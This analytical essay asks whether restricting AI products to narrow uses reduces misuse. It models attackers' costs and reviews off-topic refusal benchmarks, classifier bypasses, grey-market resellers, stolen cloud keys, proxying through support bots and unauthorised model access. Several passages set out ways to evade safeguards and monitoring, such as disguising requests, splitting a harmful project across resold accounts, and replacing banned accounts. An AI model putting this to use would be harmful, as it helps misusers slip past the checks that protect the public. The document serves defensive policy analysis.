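Now suppose the developer starts vetting API customers, which raises the cost of misusing the API to $300. The opportunists won't pay that much, so narrowing now stops them as well as the casual users, and the expected harm falls by 9%. Vetting alone would have removed no harm, because everyone would have used the product if it had stayed open at $1. Narrowing alone reduces expected harm by 9,000, and the two together reduce it by 99,000.

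If misusing the API costs $30,000, the narrowed product becomes the cheapest route, at $500. Narrowing still removes only 9% of the harm, because the highly determined actors can easily afford $500. But a stronger filter that raised the cost of misusing the product to $25,000 would now remove all of the expected harm, because nobody would find misuse worthwhile at that price.

| Cost of misusing the API | Cost of misusing the product after narrowing | Cheapest route | People stopped | Harm removed |
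|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | API | 90% | 0.8% |
| $300 | $500 | API | 99% | 9% |
| $30,000 | $500 | Product | 99% | 9% |
| $30,000 | $25,000 | Product | 100% | 100% |

Claude Security, a code scanner, gives some customers a less restricted model than the general API does, so it may resemble the case where the API costs $30,000. If one of those customers wanted to misuse the model, the scanner might be the cheapest way to do it.

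The percentages also depend on who causes the harm. If each casual user caused an expected harm of 1,000 instead of 10, narrowing would remove 45% of the total even with the API at $50. The premise that determined actors cause most of the harm would then be much weaker.

### A published version of the calculation

Clymer and colleagues developed a more detailed calculation along the same lines. They measure cost in time and consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The annual risk is

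*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Each person thus has some chance of success that grows with effort, instead of either going ahead or giving up.

Safeguards increase the time a novice needs to reach a given chance of success. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and could get ten a day from a model without safeguards, finishing in ten days. If testers find that getting around the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 40 days, and anyone who would give up sooner won't reach it. The developer estimates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant.

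The calculation covers one assistant. To apply it to a narrowed product, an analyst would need the time it takes to get around safeguards on the easiest route, which is min(*c′*, *m*). Testing only the product would give *c′*. For example, a test of Mylow might show that misuse takes 40 days, when the same help takes only 12 days through a general API.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They rely on experts to estimate several inputs, including how much time novices would invest. The simpler cost formula has the same weakness, since nobody has a reliable list of would-be attackers and how much each would spend.

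### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes everyone knows the cheapest route. Williams and colleagues questioned a similar assumption about rivals' models. Suppose a fifth of each group in the worked example doesn't know about the API. If misuse costs $50 through the API and $500 through the product, narrowing removes 2.5% of the harm instead of 0.8%, because it also stops 18 opportunists. The two highly determined actors who don't know about the API pay the $500. If misusing the product cost $25,000, they would stop too, and narrowing would remove about 21% of the harm. A stronger filter can therefore be worth having when some dangerous people don't know about the API.

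The risk of getting caught can partly be counted as a cost. If misusing the API carries a 2% chance of a penalty that a person considers as bad as losing $10,000, the expected cost of misuse rises by $200. In the worked example, that would raise the cost of using the API from $50 to $250, enough to deter the opportunists. The same penalty won't deter everyone equally. Schneier notes that members of organised crime may be willing to go to jail, while bored graduate students usually won't consider bribery or blackmail.

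Detection can also prevent harm by people it does not deter. Suppose monitoring on the API catches a tenth of those who misuse it before they do any damage, while the product has no monitoring. Narrowing the product then moves the opportunists and highly determined actors to the API, and removes nearly 11% of the harm instead of 0.8%. But if the product has the monitoring and the API has none, narrowing moves them to the unmonitored API, and expected harm rises from 989,100 to 1,090,000 even though 900 people give up.

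Switching takes time, but the formula treats a delayed attack the same as an immediate one. Krikorian conceded that the order against Fable and Mythos could add "friction and time", though he did not think that amounted to safety. A delay is useful if someone uses it, for example, to patch the software that an attacker planned to exploit. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards takes three months to push the annual risk over the developer's limit, because attempts are slow. A developer who responds within a month can prevent that. Moving from Mylow to ChatGPT probably delays someone by a few minutes, while setting up a stolen copy could take much longer.

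The formula also treats the help as equally good on every route. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker running a model on a single ordinary processor at about one token (a fragment of text) per second. A company running the same weights on better hardware gets 100 tokens per second, so a job that takes the company a day would take the attacker more than three months. The value of the result should therefore vary by route, and people would choose the route whose value most exceeds its cost, which may not be the cheapest. An opportunist might value the result at $200 if it arrives today but only $40 if it arrives in three months, and so refuse to pay $50 for the slow route.

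People can also combine routes, using the cheapest one for each step of a project. Suppose that, with effort priced in dollars, it costs $1 to find a vulnerability with a code scanner and $400 to trick the scanner into writing an attack, while with a general API it costs $400 to find the vulnerability and $1 to get the attack written. The whole project costs $401 on either service alone, but only $2 for someone who uses both.

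## How much a narrowed product withholds

The argument against narrowing rests on the premise that users can get the same harmful help another way. To test this on a real product, we need to know what its limits block and what the same user can get from the same weights elsewhere. The answers are quite different for a chat assistant told to stay on one subject and a code scanner with no chat window.

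### Assistants that rely on instructions

Models don't always follow a system prompt that confines them to one subject. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has been documented straying off topic. Similar stories spread about McDonald's and Chipotle, but both companies said the stories were false. Even true stories don't show how often assistants stray.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much narrowed products withhold, using system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt explained what the assistant was for, what it had to refuse, how to reply to anything off topic, and how to resist attempts to override its instructions. The researchers tested these prompts on 20 open models and six closed ones. Only the prompts restricted the assistants, so the results may not apply to products that add a separate topic filter.

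In English, each assistant received 50 questions that fell within its job and 3,351 that did not. The off-topic questions were harmless and came from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each assistant received them twice, once plainly and once disguised as part of its job.

The overall score is

*S* = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

where *A* is the percentage of on-topic questions the model accepts and *R* the percentage of off-topic questions it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. A model that answers everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses everything.

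| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
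| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

Mistral had the best score of any open model, although it refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. Most of the models did much worse on disguised questions. The refusal rate on these matters most for misuse, because a determined actor who fails with a plain request will probably try another wording.

Even a high refusal rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. GPT-5 let through about 37% of disguised questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro let through only 0.8%. If each attempt were independent, a person would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts with GPT-5, but would need about 85 attempts for an even chance with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

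In practice the attempts may not be independent. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% of those asked after it had answered one disguised question. Lei and colleagues also got leading closed models to answer a coding question outside their assigned job, which showed that a high score does not guarantee refusal.

A deployer can improve these results with little effort, for example by adding a reminder after each user message that tells the model to go back to its system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95, but it also cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97% to 57%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may stay on topic more reliably.

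If Lowe's could keep Mylow entirely to home improvement, Mylow would withhold exam answers, poems and general programming help, all of which ChatGPT gives to anyone. It would also withhold malware, but the topic limit adds nothing if OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked the request anyway, and if they would have let it through, the person can probably get the same help from ChatGPT. The premise therefore holds for Mylow, as long as the safeguards on the two products are about equally strong.

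A developer might monitor its own chat product more closely than it monitors traffic from a shop's website, and the shop might let people chat without an account. A shop assistant that answers unrelated questions could then be the easier route to something harmful, and narrowing it would remove some risk. Such an assistant would also provide free access to the general model, which is one reason resellers might be interested in support bots.

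### A scanner with no prompt

Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, has no chat window where a user could challenge Mythos's responses. An administrator on an Enterprise plan turns the scanner on, and a user picks a repository to scan. For each vulnerability, the scanner returns a standard category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every fix before anyone can apply it.

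The scans began running on Claude Mythos 5 on August 21, 2026, and now run on version 5.2. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific kind of output, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on the same principle. A user of one of these tools might get a list of patches but could not ask for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

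The results for chat assistants support this reasoning. In Lei and colleagues' tests, the person could write anything to the model and read whatever it wrote back. A scanner removes most of that freedom. Anthropic also prevents the scanner from giving users access to Mythos elsewhere. If a user opens Anthropic's coding tool to work on a fix, the tool runs on the models the user's organisation could already use there.

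The scanner withholds the step at which Mythos is furthest ahead, which is using a bug to take control of a program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test on 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash caused by a memory error in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the weaker Claude Opus 5 (79.4%). But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

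The gap was also large in a test on Firefox, where the models started from crashes that an older model had found. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, and Opus 5 did so in 131. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, and Anthropic turned off Mythos's safeguards for both tests. The results suggest that a list of vulnerabilities from Mythos is less useful to an attacker than a conversation with it.

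The list still has some value, and perhaps more with each version. Help Net Security reported that in a later test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. An attacker would value those bugs highly, because the software's owners are less likely to have found them with another model.

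An attacker could learn about such bugs from the scanner's findings. Anthropic describes the scanner as a tool for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic would distinguish the two. A customer could scan a library that thousands of companies use and never report the findings. The suggested fix would also help an attacker, since it shows where the vulnerability is and what is wrong.

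The attacker would then need an exploit, and could look for help from another model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the security firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and failed, but got four when it added a second, weaker model.

A malicious customer might try to influence the scan through the code they submit, since the model reads it as text. The fixed format of the findings limits what the model could return. A severity rating can carry very little information, but a suggested fix is new code and could in principle contain much more. Anthropic mentions abuse safeguards that check whether the model stays within its intended scope.

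The risk the findings add depends on what the general API offers. When the scanner moved to Mythos 5 in August, Fable 5 still blocked most searches for vulnerabilities, so Enterprise customers could get help that ordinary users of the same weights could not. On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. A malicious Enterprise customer then gained much less from the scanner, because Fable would do similar work on the same open-source library.

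### Fable, Mythos and the safeguards between them

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but give very different results when someone asks for an exploit. On Fable, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic, using the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a conversation, and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines what the probe has flagged, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation.

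Anthropic trained this system on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. The system blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs (the version a computer runs, which people cannot easily read). Anthropic treats source code differently because defenders usually have it and attackers often don't. That distinction is less useful for open-source software, since attackers can read the source too.

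According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests to version 5.2 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests fall back to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves.

Many harmless questions have triggered the safeguards. At the June launch, Anthropic said it had deliberately made them cautious and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" caused a downgrade to the weaker model, though the same question worked normally a few days later.

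Benchmark scores for version 5.1 give one measure of how much the narrowed product withholds. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The standard error of each score was about two points, so the gap is roughly twice what chance alone would typically produce. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened, according to a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo.

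The 5.1-point gap understates how much of Mythos's ability Fable withholds. The benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, so the gap mostly reflects help that the safeguards were never meant to block. On the cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gave no more help with those tasks than the older model did, and did not report separate scores for it.

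This makes the premise false for writing exploits, at least while the classifiers work. Someone who cannot get an exploit from Mythos can easily pay for the same weights under the name Fable, but will get roughly what Opus 4.8 would have written. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards.

The fallback can also make the product's behavior slightly worse. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallback models behaved a little less well than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one set of tests, attackers tried to hijack an agent using Fable 5.1. paddo notes that every successful attack came through a fallback model's answer, and none through the 2,826 answers from Fable itself. An assessment of Fable therefore has to include the fallback model Opus 4.8, even though Opus has different weights.

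### Access without the blocks

Access to Mythos itself requires vetting. At first, Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in early June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic has since opened verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2.

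Vetting makes direct access harder to get, but a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Outsiders have already gained unauthorised access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. These problems become more likely as more organisations pass vetting, but a larger programme also gives legitimate researchers less reason to look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop doesn't show whether they are, because blocks would fall if the classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests or if they missed more harmful ones.

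On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. The company again attributes the difference to the safeguards. The 0.7-point gap suggests that Fable's users now lose little on scientific work of this kind. Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the gap was 5.1 points, is a different benchmark, so the two results don't show that the gap has shrunk.

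### The bypass of June 2026

The US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their launch. In the report that prompted the order, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos and had only let through probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

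Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed they were very strong. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

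Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate such bypasses. The four proposed criteria are how far a bypass takes someone beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models ("capability gain"); how many kinds of attack it works for; how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack; and how easily someone could learn about it. The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain.

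Because this is a post-AI baseline, the same hole in Fable's safeguards will score lower as the weaker models improve, even if an attacker could do just as much damage with it. The rating is useful for deciding how quickly to respond to a bypass, but it doesn't measure the total risk from the models on sale.

### The guarded model as the alternative

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post about the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people who complained about Fable's fallback were making the wrong comparison. "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos," he wrote. "The alternative is Opus." In his view, without strict safeguards, the public would have had to use Opus all the time.

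The same correction applies to the argument about routes. When a product blocks a request, the user's alternative is the same weights on another route, with whatever safeguards that route has. For version 5.1, that alternative depended on what the user wanted.

| Request | Fable 5.1 | Claude Security | Mythos 5.1 with cyber access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find vulnerabilities in source code | Allowed | Allowed, as findings and suggested fixes | Allowed |
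| Find vulnerabilities in compiled programs | Blocked, usually with a fallback to Opus 4.8 | Not part of the service | Allowed |
| Write a working exploit | Blocked, usually with a fallback to Opus 4.8 | Not part of the service | Allowed |

In the cost formula, *m* is the cost of getting the same help by the cheapest other route, so each kind of help needs its own value of *m*, even when the weights are the same. For vulnerabilities in source code, *m* is little more than the price of using Fable. For an exploit as good as Mythos can write, *m* is the cost of defeating Fable's classifiers or of getting a vetted account, whichever is lower.

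If Anthropic added an unrestricted chat window to Claude Security, any Enterprise customer could ask Mythos for an exploit without going through the vetting. The effort of getting one would fall from *m* to almost nothing, and people who had been unwilling to make that effort might go ahead. Removing Mylow's topic limit would have no comparable effect.

Narrowing a product therefore matters most when the developer has closed off unguarded general access to the model. Claude Security's lack of a prompt is valuable because Fable's classifiers and the vetting for Mythos make the other routes difficult. If someone published an easy way to get past all of Fable's cyber safeguards, *m* would collapse, and the scanner's design would protect against very little until Anthropic fixed the safeguards.

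## General APIs, resellers and stolen credentials

The argument against narrowing also depends on determined actors having another route and accepting the expense and effort of using it. Someone Mylow turns away can open an account with OpenAI, rent a model from a cloud company, buy access from a reseller, or use someone else's key. In each case the weights stay on a server run by the developer or a cloud company.

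| Route | Price to the user | Effort and identity checks | Who can monitor the requests | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API or subscription | Full price; top subscriptions cost about $200 a month | Phone number and payment card; photo ID and a selfie for some Anthropic customers | The developer | All of the developer's |
| Authorised cloud platform | Full price, less any free credit for new customers | The cloud company's own sign-up | The cloud company; the developer may get summaries | Trained refusals, and the cloud company's classifiers and monitoring |
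| Grey-market reseller | Often 5–30% of the official price | A payment; often no personal details | The reseller reads everything; the provider can't tell who sent it | Refusals and classifiers, but bans fall on the reseller's accounts |
| Stolen key or cloud login | Nothing for the thief; about $60 a month from one reseller | A break-in, or a purchase from someone who did it | The provider, and the victim if it keeps logs | Whatever applies to the victim's account |
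| Support bot that strays off topic | Nothing | Often none | The shop and the provider | The bot's own limits, refusals and classifiers |

### The official routes

Most people can open an official account without much trouble. Anthropic asks for a phone number, a credit card and a matching billing address, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studied how people in China access Claude. In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Certain uses and warning signs trigger this check, so many customers presumably never see it.

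Someone in a country where Anthropic sells Claude can pass all of these checks honestly. The price is also low for anyone who expects to gain thousands of dollars from misuse. The main drawback for a misuser is that Anthropic knows whose account it is if a classifier flags a request. People in China face a higher barrier because Anthropic does not sell there. Since September 2025, it has also refused any business more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions.

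Cloud platforms have their own sign-up processes, which may differ from the developer's. In July 2026, AWS offered new customers $100 in credit to spend on Bedrock, and up to $100 more for completing certain tasks. Google Cloud also gives new customers credit but requires a payment card. Okta, which sells login and identity software, thought at least one reseller had probably gained access to Claude on Bedrock through fraudulent registrations.

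Logging also differs, even between models on Bedrock. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not store the customer's text (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This monitoring can catch a request as it happens, but presumably leaves an investigator less to read afterwards.

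Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they are the same on every official platform. Other safeguards can vary, and a misuser can choose the platform where they are weakest. If a cloud company sells access to a model to anyone with a payment card, a selfie check on the developer's own service does little to make that model harder to misuse.

### Transfer stations

Many developers in China buy access to Claude through what they call transfer stations. A transfer station is a server abroad that forwards a customer's request to Anthropic as if the server had made it, then passes back the reply. Qian found prices as low as 10% of Anthropic's own, with a usual rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens. Customers pay through WeChat or Alipay and change one setting in their software. Public lists rank the stations by price and reliability.

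Other investigators have found similar or larger discounts. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, the programmer Willison (2026) summarised a July 2026 investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found a package that gave the equivalent of $3,333 in official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), less than 2% of the official price. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97% on underground markets, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a *Financial Times* report. Some sellers there promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account.

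Okta described a smaller service called Poison Claude, which charges 5–15% of the official price per token, depending on the model. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service that Okta examined also had fewer than 1,000 users. The Chinese market appears to be much larger. The ten busiest resellers that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month, according to extracts on skybrian's link page, though one customer may account for many visits.

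Resellers keep prices down by exploiting free credits, bulk discounts and flat-rate subscriptions, and some use accounts opened with stolen cards. Qian doubts that this explains the lowest prices. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that the real profit comes from collecting customers' prompts and the model's replies, which other companies could use to train their own models. Qian could not verify how widely resellers sell these records.

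A 90% discount matters more to a student who writes code with Claude all day than to a determined actor, who could afford the official price anyway. For the determined actor, the main attraction is that the account belongs to somebody else. Poison Claude takes cryptocurrency, and Okta notes that many of these services don't ask for personal information.

Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a developer in a blocked country to reach a model without being traced. She seems right about access, but the customers she describes are students, hobbyists and technology workers who want a better model or a lower price. Her evidence shows that people planning serious harm could use these methods, but it doesn't show whether any have.

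Banning accounts does not stop resellers for long. Different people supply the accounts, run the servers and find the customers, so a new proxy service can replace a banned one within hours. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the company uses evolving detection systems, including identity verification, and has worked to disrupt proxy networks, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*.

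### What the buyer gets

A reseller's customer can't easily check which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs, in the code published with academic papers. They found 17 services that 187 papers had used. They tested three of these in depth, with the same eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses at which a service offers a particular model).

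To identify the models, the researchers sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one but gave noticeably different answers. The method was correct 96% of the time on models the researchers had set up themselves, so its errors are unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches.

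At two of the three services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Someone who paid for GPT-5 to help with malware would have received much weaker help. But some mismatches were with a larger or newer model. One service's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, and two services' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed at all three services.

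Gemini 2.5 Flash also passed the identity check at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause of the drop from the outside.

They also sent harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks and scored how harmful the answers were. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. In one test, GPT-5-mini scored higher through a reseller (0.05) than through OpenAI (0.01), although both scores are very low. Someone trying to misuse a model therefore can't count on a reseller's version being more willing to help, and it may be much less useful.

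The audit has limits as evidence about criminals. Its services came from academic code, it did not test Claude, and Zhang and colleagues warn against applying the results to the other 14 services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time they finished the paper.

Substitution raises the cost of this route by an amount that depends on the buyer. Suppose half of all resellers supply the promised model and each charges $60 a month. A buyer who picks at random would, on average, pay two resellers, or $120, to find one that supplies it. That is still cheap, but the estimate assumes the buyer can recognise the right model. Qian notes that a swap tends to show only on complex tasks. An experienced programmer can test whether a piece of code works, while a novice following instructions in an unfamiliar subject may not realise that the instructions are wrong.

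The reseller can also read every prompt, since it has to forward them. Developers quoted by Qian warn that operators could use what they read for fraud or blackmail. Anyone who asks for help with an extortion scheme gives evidence of it to a stranger who already runs an illicit business, and police might find the same evidence if they seized the server. For anyone with a lot to lose, these risks may outweigh the benefit of hiding from Anthropic.

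### Stolen credentials

Some resellers sell access stolen from businesses that don't know they are paying for it. A thief obtains a key or login for a company's cloud account and runs models on it. The security company Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024 and estimated that one attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024).

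Losses have grown since then. In November 2026, Google reported cases in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some organisations lost as much as $1 million in total before they cut off the thieves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that the victims included banks and other financial companies, retailers, technology firms and transport companies on three continents. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year, but that a real ecosystem was now emerging.

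Often one group steals the credentials and another sells the access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that the sellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool stolen credentials, measure each customer's use and hide where requests come from. Buyers therefore need no hacking skills. Jet Night, one of these services, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes that only stolen keys could make such a price profitable.

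The service is less dependable than an official one. A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Charges on that scale attract attention, and Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. One customer who sends a few hundred requests is much less likely to set off a billing alarm.

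The average price of an AI service account on underground forums also more than doubled in 2026, according to Infor.pl's report on Google's research. Collier said that criminals pay little for private accounts but will pay for company accounts. Higher prices could reflect stronger demand or better defences, but either way they are too low to deter someone who expects a large return. In the worked example, where misusing a general API cost $50, Jet Night's price would deter only casual users.

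Some capable attackers seem to care more about avoiding monitoring than about price. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running open models on cloud servers it had broken into, which kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial APIs. The group may also have wanted free computing power, but it could have bought access to a hosted model for very little, which suggests that monitoring can deter some attackers from using commercial APIs.

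### Support bots as a source of access

Resellers can also get model access through products limited to a narrow purpose. Lenhard found that they route customers' requests through poorly protected support chatbots, as well as through accounts they get from free trials and payment fraud. He writes that any support chatbot without strict guardrails "is ripe for having traffic proxied through it". Google also reports that people have manipulated support bots into writing code.

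If Mylow, Lowe's shopping assistant, answered questions on any topic, a reseller could use software to send it a stranger's programming question and return the answer, at Lowe's expense. OpenAI would receive the request under Lowe's account, so it could not ban the person who wrote it without Lowe's help. Suspending the account would take the assistant away from genuine shoppers.

A topic limit on a shop's support bot removes this route. The comparison with ChatGPT misses this benefit, because ChatGPT may give the same help but OpenAI knows which account asked for it. The benefit is probably small for now. Google found that more serious thieves go directly for the underlying models, where they can use a stolen key without a shop's instructions restricting the answers. A support bot may also run on a cheaper model or limit the length of its answers.

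That could change as official routes become stricter. Lenhard expects identity checks by Anthropic and others to push abuse towards companies that build products on the models. In the worked example, narrowing a product removed more harm once the developer vetted its API customers. Likewise, restricting a support bot such as Mylow to topics like paint would remove more harm if OpenAI checked its own customers more carefully.

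### The Mythos Preview case

Vetting makes a route harder to use, but more so for strangers than for people who work for a vetted organisation or one of its suppliers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

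The members of the group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos shared an interest in unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from its knowledge of Anthropic's naming conventions. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). The group used an insider's access and a good guess, and did not need to steal the weights or defeat the model's refusals.

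The group used Mythos regularly over the next two weeks and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the members kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. The Next Web reports that they said they were motivated by curiosity. If Tom's Hardware is right, the risk of detection limited what they did with the model even after access controls had failed.

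Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that the leak was bound to happen. About 40 companies had access to the model, and he thought thousands of people at those companies could probably use it. He also said that China must already have broken in, but he was guessing from how easily the forum members had gained access.

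The case suggests that the cost of the cheapest other route, *m* in the cost formula, varies greatly from person to person. It was close to zero for the contractor's employee, but someone without that connection would have had to find and corrupt an insider or break into a vendor. Vetting can therefore keep out most determined actors and still fail against the few who have such a connection.

### The safeguards that still apply

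Misusing a hosted model takes more than access to it. A reseller's customer still sends requests to a model that has its trained refusals, and the provider can still run classifiers on every message. If the reseller opened its account with Anthropic, a request to Fable for a working exploit goes through the same classifiers as anyone else's. The $60 or so that the customer pays covers only access, so they also need a jailbreak that works.

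Resellers weaken safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, and has used this to find and ban a network that produced search engine spam. Qian points out that someone would be much harder to spot if they split a harmful project across several resold accounts so that each request looked innocent on its own.

Replacement accounts also let people keep testing the safeguards after a ban. Suppose each disguised request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the provider bans an account after 20 attempts. A person with one account has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban. With four free replacements, they can make 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 63% even though the safeguards are no weaker.

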